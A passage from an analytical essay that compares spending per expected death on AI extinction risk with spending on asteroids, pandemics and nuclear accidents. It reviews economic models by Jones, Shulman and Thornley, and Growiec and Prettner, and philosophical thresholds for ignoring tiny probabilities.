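| Eight smaller funders | $202 million | Manifund's estimates |
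| UK AI Security Institute | $89 million | Yearly budget |
| US CAISI | $11 million | Yearly budget |
| Nvidia and Mercor | $55 million | Pledges, Nvidia's spread over five years |
| Total | $2.0 billion | |

### How much of it concerns extinction?

Only part of the $2 billion is meant to reduce extinction risk, and the funders do not report that part separately. Coefficient Giving's reasoning comes closest to that behind an expected death toll. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) why it took up AI safety about ten years ago: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which expects to give $64 million in 2026, also gives mostly to reduce existential risk from AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* attributes 86 per cent of its 2025 grants to AI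 and 7 per cent to biosecurity.

If the fund's AI share is the same this year, these two funders account for about $1.06 billion, roughly half of the total. But even there, much of the money pays for training, policy work and information about AI, which might help with many problems.

Public money goes to a more mixed set of purposes. Of the seven research areas the AI Security Institute gives as examples, three (alignment, control and autonomy) deal with AI that behaves in ways people did not intend or evades their control. The other four are cyber misuse, safeguards against misuse, influence on people's views, and the resilience of society. The American centre's work is less closely related to extinction. NIST (2026) lists its focus areas as the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Gates and Szakal describe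 plans for 2027 to test AI systems for cybersecurity and for chemical and biological threats. Such tests might help prevent a catastrophe, but NIST does not present them as work on extinction.

Dividing the whole $2 billion by expected deaths from extinction therefore overstates what society spends on each one. This can be corrected by counting only the money most clearly meant for extreme risks, or by counting more of the deaths that the full $2 billion might prevent. The superforecasters' 2022 estimates imply 426,000 expected deaths a year from extinction by AI, and at least 622,000 when catastrophes with survivors are included. Using the larger figure lowers spending per expected death from about $4,700 to about $3,200.

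### AI beside the other risks

A spending ratio is the yearly spending on a risk divided by its annualised toll. This gives the amount spent per expected death, which is different from the cost of saving a life.

For every AI estimate, the table below uses a world population of 8.3 billion and the 74 years to 2100. Asteroid spending is the $300 million that Congress gave NASA's new telescope, as reported by Kiraly. The pandemic figure combines the Pandemic Fund's grants, the money the fund says it has mobilised from others, and more than $150 million that Coefficient Giving had committed to biosecurity by September. For nuclear accidents, the table adds the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget to the industry's $4 billion of improvements after Fukushima, spread over 15 years. "Public" means money spent by the Pandemic Fund or by public bodies, even if companies supplied it through fees.

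| Risk | Expected deaths a year | All spending | Ratio, all money | Public spending | Ratio, public money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI at 0.38% by 2100 | 426,000 | $2.0 billion | $4,700 | $100 million | $230 |
| AI at 0.12% by 2100 | 135,000 | $2.0 billion | $15,000 | $100 million | $740 |
| AI at 0.01% by 2100 | 11,000 | $2.0 billion | $180,000 | $100 million | $8,900 |
| AI at one in a million by 2100 | 112 | $2.0 billion | $18 million | $100 million | $890,000 |
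| Asteroids | 91 | $300 million | $3.3 million | $300 million | $3.3 million |
| Pandemics | 2.5 million | $3.0 billion | $1,200 | $0.35 to $2.9 billion | $140 to $1,150 |
| Nuclear accidents | 410 | $1.3 billion | $3.1 million | $1.0 billion | $2.4 million |

At the superforecasters' extinction estimate of 0.38 per cent, asteroids receive about 700 times as much money per expected death as AI. At 0.01 per cent, the upper limit usually attributed to LeCun, they receive 18 times as much. AI receives more per expected death than asteroids only at the lowest estimate, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2100, and only if private money is counted. With public money alone, AI receives about a quarter as much as asteroids at that estimate.

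The spending figures for the other risks are all incomplete, so their true ratios are higher. The mismatch is greatest in the nuclear row, which divides American spending by worldwide expected deaths. The United States has about a quarter of the world's reactors. If it also had a quarter of the expected deaths, the ratio for all money would be about $12 million per expected death. The pandemic row leaves out rich countries' spending on their own preparation, which could easily exceed everything it includes.

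When all money is counted, pandemics receive the least per expected death, mainly because their toll comes from simulations. The superforecasters' forecasts imply at least 279,000 pandemic deaths a year, and with that toll, spending per expected death rises to about $11,000. That is more than twice the figure for AI at an extinction estimate of 0.38 per cent, so whether AI or pandemics receive less per expected death depends on which pandemic estimate one accepts. It would take a much larger change in the estimates to close the gap between AI and asteroids.

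### The estimate at which AI and asteroids are equal

Let S be yearly spending on AI risk, A yearly spending on asteroids and D the yearly toll from asteroids. The break-even estimate p, at which AI and asteroids have the same spending ratio, satisfies

S ÷ (p × 8.3 billion ÷ 74) = A ÷ D.

Solving for p gives

p = (S × D × 74) ÷ (A × 8.3 billion).

If $2.0 billion is spent on AI risk, and $300 million on asteroids, which cause 91 expected deaths a year, the two receive equal money per expected death when p, the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, is about 5.4 in a million, or 1 in 185,000. At any higher estimate, AI receives less per expected death than asteroids do. Estimates with other end dates can be compared with the equivalent threshold of about 610 expected deaths a year. The superforecasters' estimate of one in a million by 2030 is above it, at 2,100 a year, because the risk is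 spread over so few years. Thorstad's estimate of one in five million by 2070 is well below it, at 38 a year.

The result moves in direct proportion to AI spending and to the asteroid toll, and in inverse proportion to asteroid spending.

| Change to the inputs | Break-even estimate by 2100 |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 in 185,000 |
| AI philanthropy at its 2025 level, for total spending of $721 million | 1 in 510,000 |
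| Only the $1.06 billion most clearly meant for extreme AI risks | 1 in 350,000 |
| AI companies spend another $2 billion a year | 1 in 92,000 |
| Worldwide asteroid spending is $600 million | 1 in 370,000 |
| Asteroids kill 60 people a year | 1 in 280,000 |
| Asteroids kill 160 people a year | 1 in 105,000 |
| Public money only | 1 in 3.7 million |

The lower estimate of asteroid deaths allows for surveys since 2010. These would reduce the 91 expected deaths by about 30, by cutting the share of large asteroids still undiscovered from 15 to 5 per cent. The higher estimate follows from Newberry's figures.

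None of these changes brings the break-even estimate near LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent. If AI companies were spending another $2 billion and the asteroid toll were 160, the break-even would be about 1 in 53,000, a fifth of that ceiling. The result for public money is less secure. On Thorstad's estimate, public spending per expected death is currently slightly lower for AI than for asteroids, but the extra British money would reverse that if the institute spent it over three years.

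Philanthropic spending may soon grow enough to affect this comparison. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that planned share listings, mainly by Anthropic and OpenAI, would create $370 billion of new charitable assets. Berger told Smith that if donors spent a tenth of this each year, they would give around $40 billion a year to causes of all kinds. If a tenth of that went to AI risk, total spending on AI risk would be about $6 billion a year and the break-even estimate would be about 1 in 62,000. To match spending per expected death from asteroids at an extinction estimate of 0.01 per cent, AI risk spending would have to reach $37 billion a year, almost all of the new giving. At 0.38 per cent it would have to reach $1.4 trillion a year, an impractical sum that is so large because asteroids are expected to kill so few people.

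### The ranking when future lives count

Including future generations changes the order. The next table adds the expected loss of future lives to the expected deaths, using the Earth-bound figure of 100 trillion future lives prevented by extinction. For pandemics it uses the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.012 per cent for extinction by natural or engineered pathogens. For asteroids it uses the 1-in-150-million chance per century that an object more than 10 kilometres wide will hit the Earth. The lower end of the asteroid range is based on a 1 per cent chance that such an impact would cause extinction, and the upper end on certainty that it would.

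| Risk | Expected lives lost a year | Spending per expected life lost, all money |
|---|---|---|
| AI at 0.38% by 2100 | 5.1 billion | $0.39 |
| AI at 0.12% by 2100 | 1.6 billion | $1.20 |
| AI at 0.01% by 2100 | 135 million | $15 |
| Pandemics | 162 million | $19 |
| AI at one in a million by 2100 | 1.4 million | $1,500 |
| Asteroids | 160 to 6,800 | $44,000 to $1.9 million |
| Nuclear accidents | 410 | $3.1 million |

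At an extinction estimate of 0.38 per cent, AI now has the lowest ratio, below that of pandemics. At one in a million, AI's ratio falls from the highest to far below those of asteroids and nuclear accidents. The extinction estimate at which AI and asteroids have equal ratios falls from 1 in 185,000 to between 1 in 30 million and 1 in 1.3 billion, depending on how likely a 10-kilometre impact is to kill everyone. If only public money counts, AI at 0.01 per cent also falls clearly below pandemics, at $0.74 per expected life lost against $2 to $18.

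The ranking of AI and pandemics still depends on the pathogen estimate. If the biological specialists are right that engineered pathogens have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, the pandemic ratio falls to $0.22 per expected death, the lowest of all.

Even a much shorter future would reverse the original order of AI and pandemics in spending per expected death. With the superforecasters' extinction estimates for both risks and the simulated pandemic deaths, the two spending ratios are equal when extinction would prevent about 25 billion future lives. That is about three times the number of people now alive, and less than the 40 billion future lives expected if humanity faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction in every later century.

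## Does a larger expected toll mean that more should be spent?

A spending ratio shows how much is spent on a risk relative to its size, but spending is justified by the deaths it prevents. If nobody could reduce a danger, it would deserve no money even if its expected toll ran to millions. A small danger might deserve a lot if the remedy were cheap. The relevant measure is therefore the cost per life saved, which Newberry estimated for asteroid surveys.

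### One risk, two prices

At an extinction estimate of 0.01 per cent, the expected death toll from AI is 830,000. If a $1 billion programme removes a hundredth of that risk, it prevents 8,300 expected deaths at about $120,000 each, far below the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million value of a statistical life. If it removes only a ten-thousandth of the same risk, it prevents 83 expected deaths at about $12 million each, slightly below that value.

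At $14.2 million a life, $1 billion is well spent if it prevents at least 70 expected deaths. The table gives the share of each risk that the money would have to remove.

| Extinction estimate for AI | Share to remove, counting everyone | Share to remove, counting only Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 0.01% by 2100 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 480 |
| 0.0001% by 2030 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 5 |
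| 0.00002% by 2070 | 1 in 24 | More than the whole risk |

A larger expected toll makes spending easier to justify, because removing the same share of it saves more people. But the share that money can remove may vary even more than the toll does. If $1 billion removed only a millionth of a 0.38 per cent risk, each life saved would cost $32 million, about a thousand times Newberry's estimate for past asteroid surveys. The share removed per dollar also tends to fall as spending grows, because the best projects usually get money first.

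### Jones's opening sum

Jones's 2025 paper begins with a calculation that leaves out how effective the spending would be. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones concludes that if the risk is spread over two decades, spending about 5 per cent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

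The same sum gives much smaller amounts for the low estimates, especially if the payments continue until 2100.

| Extinction estimate | Value of removing it, per person | Share of GDP a year for 20 years | Share of GDP a year until 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | 5.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.38% | $38,000 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 0.06% | 0.016% |

Even the last figure comes to about $4.6 billion a year for the United States, more than twice what the whole world now spends on AI risk. But these figures are the most it would be worth paying to remove the entire risk, and no available measure would do that.

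### Jones's model

The full model adds effectiveness. A typical American divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction that arrives at the end of a fixed period. The main version makes these assumptions:

- Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1 per cent, and the danger comes in ten years.
- Spending can never remove more than half of the risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would halve the removable part, lowering the total risk from 1 to 0.75 per cent.
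- A life is worth $10 million now, or about 180 years of average consumption, and three-quarters of that in ten years, when a 40-year-old will have 30 years left instead of 40.
- People not yet born have no weight.

If x is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (½)ˣ.

Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how this result changes when one assumption changes.

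| Assumption changed | Recommended share of GDP a year | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those now alive | 29.5% | 0.56% |

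Jones also ran ten million simulations with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent and a wide range of values for effectiveness. With no weight on future people, the best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones gives the example of a 0.1 per cent risk, for which the best amount is zero if the other assumptions stay the same. Solving his equation for other risks shows that the best amount is zero below a risk of about 0.24 per cent, which includes 0.01 per cent. At 0.38 per cent, it is about 5 per cent of GDP a year.

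However, the recommendations for large spending are inconsistent with the value Jones places on a life. Paying 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs each person about $134,000 and lowers their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. That is roughly $40 million per life saved, four times the value he assumes. Jones also calculates that removing all of the removable risk would be worth 60 per cent of one year's income, yet the recommended plan costs 158 per cent of a year's income and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

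The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The equation expresses the value of life in years of consumption but spending in ten-year periods, so spending looks ten times cheaper than it is. With both in years, the first dollar buys only about 42 cents of benefit. In the main version, optimal spending is then zero unless the initial risk is above about 2.4 per cent. The simulations use the same equation, so their averages are too high as well.

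This correction weakens the case for spending several per cent of GDP, but not the case for spending a few billion dollars. The main version assumes that the first $1 billion removes only about one part in 83,000 of the risk. That would save about 41 Americans at $24 million each, which is too expensive even by the Department of Transportation's standard. It would also save about 950 people in other countries, and counting them lowers the cost to about $1 million per life.

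A simpler rule avoids the problem with units. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, rewrites Jones's condition in dollars:

best total spending per person = responsiveness × remaining risk × value of a life.

Responsiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01. With responsiveness at 0.01 and each life valued at $10 million, the rule implies spending $1,000 per person for a 1 per cent risk, $380 for 0.38 per cent and $10 for 0.01 per cent. The last two amounts come to about $1.7 billion and $46 million a year for the United States if spread over the years to 2100. The US government's centre for testing AI gets about $11 million, so either estimate could justify a larger budget for it. But Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, so at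 0.01 per cent the rule doesn't justify more American spending overall unless responsiveness is much higher or foreign lives are counted.

In slides for an August 2025 talk, Jones says that spending a third of one per cent of GDP, or $100 billion, is "straightforward to justify". If this means spending that much every year for ten years to reduce a 1 per cent risk, justifying it requires a responsiveness of about 0.03. That is a much weaker assumption than the 15.8 per cent plan needs, but no direct evidence supports it either.

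### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar case using the methods American agencies already apply to roads and pollution. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and count only disasters that kill at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at 17 per cent over a century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade.

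They propose precautions that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk over that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows.

1. At least five of the world's nine billion people would die in such a disaster, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
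3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value in the range the Department of Transportation then used, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7 per cent a year for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end, reduces this to $646 billion.

The benefits are more than 1.5 times the costs, even if benefits to foreigners are not counted. Americans already alive would gain about 80 per cent of the years of life saved. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

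The calculation depends mostly on the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which is a judgement about what the precautions would achieve. It also has little to do with AI, because at most $10 billion of the money is for AI safety and governance, and most of the rest is for pandemics. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0.01 per cent by 2100 cannot accept that AI work would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, since that is ten times the whole risk.

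Taken separately, and with the same cautious values, the $10 billion would be justified if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.00085 percentage points. If the risk to 2100 is 0.38 per cent, spread evenly over time, that reduction is less than 2 per cent of the coming decade's risk. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, the reduction is about 63 per cent of the decade's risk, which is much harder to achieve. Counting smaller AI disasters would make the spending easier to justify. Shulman and Thornley use this argument for pandemics, where they think the precautions would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid.

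They prefer this approach to arguments from future generations partly for political reasons. A government that gave overwhelming weight to future lives might cut pensions and medical care to fund tiny reductions in extinction risk, and voters would soon remove it. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports spending more than governments do now without leading to such cuts.

### Setting AI's benefits against its risks

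The calculations so far assume that powerful AI will arrive. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks whether society should use it at all. In the paper's simplest model, AI raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

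If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption is equally valuable, and society should use the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it is 2, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life, and society should stop after about four and a half years, accepting a 4 per cent risk. If it is 3, society should accept a 2 per cent risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start using the AI, for any of these three values.

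Longer lives change the answer more than greater wealth does. In the 2025 slides, Jones reports that even people with a coefficient of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 per cent if AI halved death rates. People who think only of their own survival care about their total chance of dying, whether from cancer or from AI. On this reasoning, as on Bostrom's, an extinction estimate below one per cent is a poor argument for giving up AI that could bring such benefits, though it can still justify safety research.

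Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a planner choosing for humanity between ordinary growth of 1.75 per cent a year and an economy run entirely by AI that grows at 30 per cent. In their baseline, the coefficient is 1.5 and the planner discounts the future by 3 per cent a year. The planner then rejects the technology if AI's takeover of decision-making brings an immediate, one-off chance of extinction above 0.28 per cent. With a coefficient of 1 the limit rises to 45 per cent, and with 2 it falls to about 0.001 per cent.

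The baseline limit of 0.28 per cent applies to the chance of extinction once AI has taken over, whereas the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent allows for the chance that this never happens. Growiec and Prettner illustrate the 0.38 per cent with a 20 per cent chance that such AI arrives, a 10 per cent chance that it then takes over, and a 19 per cent chance that disaster follows. The 19 per cent should be compared with the limit, because both are conditional on a takeover.

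The limit is low largely because the model values life so highly. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be no better than death. With a coefficient of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones puts it at six years, based on the values American agencies use. Using six in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the limit from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. Their warning that a planner should tolerate almost no risk therefore depends on valuing life about 70 times as highly as Jones does.

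### LeCun's estimate in the model

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the danger if AI could not be stopped, using a coefficient of 1, which they consider conservative. They write that even for LeCun's estimate, the planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year, forever.

This result is based on a risk of about 2 per cent, 200 times LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent. To illustrate LeCun's figure, the paper assumes a 50 per cent chance that transformative AI arrives, a 1 per cent chance that it takes over, a 1 per cent chance that it is misaligned from the start, and a 1 per cent chance that an initially aligned system later goes wrong and cannot be corrected. The last two add up to about 2 per cent, and multiplying that by the first two gives about 0.01 per cent. The calculation of what to pay leaves out the first two, so it applies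 to a planner who already knows that AI will take over.

With 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the planner would give up about 25 per cent of consumption to avoid the 2 per cent risk, half of which would come only after 50 years. For an immediate risk of 0.01 per cent, the same formula gives about 0.2 per cent of consumption. That is far below 10 per cent, though still more than $100 a year for the average American. Growiec and Prettner also made the breakdown themselves, and they warn readers not to attribute it to LeCun, whom they elsewhere describe as confidently putting the risk at zero.

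### Nobody knows what a dollar buys

All these calculations need a figure for how much risk a dollar removes, but none of the models measures it. Jones assumes a range, Shulman and Thornley make a judgement, and Growiec and Prettner ask only what complete safety would be worth. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), which is about Jones's paper, noted that many people trying to reduce the risk accuse one another of increasing it.

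As with the asteroid surveys, a decision may need only a minimum estimate of how much risk the spending would remove, so uncertainty about the exact amount matters less than it seems. A sceptic could more reasonably doubt that $1 billion would remove one part in 12,000 of a 0.01 per cent risk than that it would remove one part in 450,000 of a 0.38 per cent risk.

Uncertainty about whether a programme lowers or raises the risk is more serious. If a programme has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a thousandth and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by a thousandth, the expected cut is only one part in 5,000. With an extinction risk of 0.01 per cent, a $1 billion programme would then cost about $6 million per life saved. If the chances were even, it would save nobody in expectation, however large the risk. This is a reason to choose projects carefully and to pay for research into which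 ones work, but it does not imply that every project is as likely to harm as to help.

### Are existing budgets a better guide?

Some economists prefer to infer the value of preventing extinction from what governments already pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses spending on asteroid defence. She estimates a yearly chance of 2.4 in a million that an impact would destroy the United States, and guesses that planetary defence has halved it at a cost of $3 billion. Over ten years, that implies about $750,000 for each American life saved, a tenth of Jones's benchmark.

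But 2.4 in a million a year is about 800 expected American deaths a year, compared with the National Research Council's 91 for the whole world. Chevalier gets such a high figure by treating an asteroid big enough to destroy one city as one that would kill everyone in the country. The figure also leaves out what surveys have found about larger asteroids. The American share of the council's toll is about four deaths a year. Halving the council's toll for a decade would save about 19 Americans at roughly $160 million each, or 455 people worldwide at $6.6 million each. Asteroid budgets therefore do not show that governments place a low value on lives when extinction is possible.

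Chevalier's explanations of why budgets might be too low are more persuasive. Voters find it hard to judge small probabilities, and much of the benefit of preventing extinction goes to other countries. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so a government that counts only its own citizens ignores 96 per cent of the lives saved. Each government can also hope that another will pay. Shulman and Thornley suggest sharing the cost, which could make a $1 trillion programme worthwhile for a group of countries even if it was too expensive for any one of them.

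Philanthropists face a stricter test than governments. Another commenter on the forum post pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. To match that, $1 billion would have to save 200,000 people, by removing about a quarter of a 0.01 per cent risk or one part in 160 of a 0.38 per cent risk. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), who wrote the post, agreed but said Jones was addressing policymakers, who use the value of a statistical life. A project that saves a life for $120,000 is an excellent use of a transport budget but a poor use of money a donor would otherwise spend on malaria nets, unless the donor also gives weight to future lives.

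### Research, regulation or delay

A lack of money may not be the main obstacle. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari notes that Jones's model treats safety spending as separate from the pace of AI, although most proposals for reducing the risk would affect both.

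Delaying powerful AI could also lead to deaths, as in Bostrom's models. If it would prevent even 1 per cent of the roughly 62 million deaths each year, a year's delay would result in about 620,000 more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of extinction by 0.0075 percentage points. That is a fiftieth of a 0.38 per cent risk but three-quarters of a 0.01 per cent risk, so a long pause is much harder to justify at the lower estimate.

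Rules can also reduce the risk without a general delay, for instance by requiring tests before release. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips used to train AI and spending the proceeds on safety research. According to Gilson, Jones compares the race between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps going because stopping alone would not stop the others. A larger research budget would not change that incentive, but a tax or an international agreement could. Companies and their customers would bear most of the cost, so little of it would appear in any budget for AI safety.

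## Could chances this small be negligible all the same?

In cost-benefit analysis, every cut in risk has some value, however small the risk was to begin with. Some philosophers disagree because they believe in a negligibility threshold, a probability below which a risk deserves no weight in a decision. On their view, it would be a mistake to multiply an extinction estimate below that threshold by 8.3 billion people.

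### Where to put the threshold

The French naturalist Buffon proposed the best-known threshold in a 1777 essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. He looked for a danger that sensible people ignore and chose the chance that a man of 56 dies within the next 24 hours, which he calculated from mortality tables as 1 in 10,190. Since a healthy man of that age does not fear dying that day, Buffon concluded that any chance of 1 in 10,000 or less should count as zero. The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli approved of the method but pointed out that people who are already ill do fear death, and he thought the threshold should be closer to 1 in 100,000.

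The historian Edward Gibbon agreed that people ignore such chances, but blamed thoughtlessness. In *Memoirs of My Life and Writings*, he asks whether we would be "perfectly easy" if a public lottery were choosing someone to die at once and our name were on one of the ten thousand tickets.

Modern defenders of ignoring tiny chances worry more about what happens to people who never ignore them. In an example called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The story is almost certainly false, but if you simply multiply the payoff by its probability, a large enough promise makes paying seem worthwhile however much you doubt it. The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who reason this way can needlessly end up poor and "on death's door". He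 would count very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake.

Kosonen's philosophy thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), gives Monton's threshold for negligible chances as 1 in 2 quadrillion, and an earlier one from the French mathematician Condorcet as 1 in 144,768.

| Threshold | Basis | Low AI estimates it would dismiss |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | A man of 56 dying within a day | LeCun's ceiling, superforecasters by 2030, Thorstad |
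| Bernoulli, 1 in 100,000 | The same, leaving out the sick | Superforecasters by 2030, Thorstad |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | Difference between the daily risks of death at 47 and at 37 | Superforecasters by 2030, Thorstad |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Personal choice, within reason | None above zero |

The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent by 2100, or 1 in 263, is well above all four thresholds. Monton's threshold is so low that nobody could show the risk from AI to be below it. Even if an argument for AI's safety had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of extinction given a flaw would have to be under 1 in 2 trillion for the risk to fall below that threshold.

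Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that poor evidence is another reason to ignore some very low probabilities. But poor evidence also means that an estimate of one in a million for extinction from AI could easily be too low.

### Cutting a risk into slices

The main problem with thresholds is that small risks add up. In Buffon's own example, a daily risk of death of 1 in 10,190 comes to about 3.5 per cent over a year, so a man who dismissed it every morning would never make a will. Buffon foresaw a version of this objection. He admitted that a man who takes charge of a friend's money writes a note about it the same day, but he attributed this to honesty towards the friend rather than fear of death. Yet the note protects the friend mainly because the man might die.

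The same thing happens with AI. The table shows the 0.38 per cent divided into equal shares by year and by developer, on the illustrative assumption that ten developers contribute equally to the risk.

| Part of the risk | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, to 2100 | 1 in 263 | 31.5 million |
| One developer, to 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 3.2 million |
| All developers, one year | 1 in 19,500 | 426,000 |
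| One developer, one year | 1 in 195,000 | 43,000 |
| One developer, one day | 1 in 71 million | 117 |

Each company's managers could decide every January that the coming year's risk was below Buffon's, Bernoulli's and Condorcet's thresholds. After 740 such decisions in total, the companies would have ignored all 31.5 million expected deaths. Monton's threshold is much harder to exploit this way, because each decision could cover only about three thousandths of a second of one company's work.

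Pruss (2022) considers this kind of accumulation the biggest objection to ignoring small probabilities, and suggests applying the rule to whole policies instead of single decisions. The 0.38 per cent risk from a policy of building AI until 2100 would then count in full. But someone has to decide which decisions belong to one policy. Buffon would ignore the superforecasters' one-in-a-million risk by 2030 if it were considered alone, but not the 0.38 per cent risk by 2100 that includes it.

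Grouping decisions also makes one person's duty depend on what strangers do. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with only a tiny chance of stopping it. If each operator ignores that chance, the asteroid almost certainly hits, although together they would almost certainly have stopped it. If the operators must consider their joint chance, each should try when there are many systems, but a lone operator should not bother. An AI company whose work carried a 1-in-20,000 chance of extinction could likewise ignore that risk if it were the only such company, but not if it had ten similar rivals, even though its own work would be equally dangerous in both cases.

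In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao also considers whole series of decisions but reaches the opposite conclusion. Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a series in which every choice has the highest expected value. Extinction would cut such a series short, but a government that ignored each of the many smaller risks it faces would make the same mistake as the inspector who passed all thousand dams.

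### Better versions of the rule

The simplest rule ignores each outcome whose own probability is below the threshold. The answer then depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes, because "extinction in March 2071" is far less likely than "extinction". The rule also makes expected deaths drop abruptly at the threshold. Under Buffon's threshold, a 1-in-9,999 chance of extinction counts as 830,000 expected deaths, and a 1-in-10,000 chance counts as none. A precaution that lowered the risk from the first to the second, a reduction of about 1 in 100 million, would be worth as much as one that removed it completely. Kosonen notes that a vague threshold would reduce this kind of problem. But she also takes up a point from Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, that no threshold rules out every objectionable gamble without also ruling out others.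 A chance just above the threshold can still outweigh everything else if the stakes are high enough.

The simple rule even treats a free lottery ticket as no better than nothing. A second version fixes this by using tiny chances to break ties, but it still goes wrong in more complicated cases. Tail discounting, as Kosonen calls it, ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end. Describing the outcomes in finer detail no longer matters, because every outcome at the bad end counts towards the same slice.

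Tail discounting also gives less reason to ignore AI risk than a simple threshold does. LeCun's ceiling of 0.01 per cent equals Buffon's threshold, but humanity could die out in other ways too. Adding the superforecasters' 0.012 per cent for pathogens brings the total to about 1 in 4,500. Ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 leaves more than half of that total, and any reduction in the AI risk would reduce what is left.

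Even so, Kosonen shows that someone who follows tail discounting can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. This can happen because a chance that is negligible today may become serious when new information arrives. Suppose a one-in-a-million disaster can happen only after a warning sign, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing. If the sign appears, the risk becomes one in a thousand, and a follower of Buffon would want strong defences at once. Today the same person would pay nothing to have those defences ready, despite knowing they would want them if the sign appeared.

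A sceptic could instead apply the threshold to the chance that a precaution makes a difference. To be just worth its cost, a $1 billion programme would have to prevent about 70 expected deaths, which means lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 118 million. That is below every threshold in the table except Monton's, so a sceptic using any of the others would reject the programme even at an extinction estimate of 0.38 per cent.

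Ignoring chances this small would also rule out ordinary precautions. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it difficult to name a view that undermines the case for the usual projects to protect the long-term future without also undermining the case for seat belts, voting and safer reactors. A reactor improvement that lowered the yearly chance of another Chernobyl by 1 in 100,000 would be worthless under Buffon's threshold. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) concludes that ignoring tiny probabilities does not defeat the case for caring about future generations. One could reply to the sceptic by asking whether everyone working on a risk together has a fair chance of making a difference, but this brings back the problem of the lone asteroid operator.

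### One person's yearly risk

Regulators also set thresholds for the yearly risk to a single person. Two from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), can be compared with the AI estimates. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable when it is imposed on members of the public. It calls a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable", since people already face a background risk of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Between these thresholds, a risk is tolerable only if it brings benefits and those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable.

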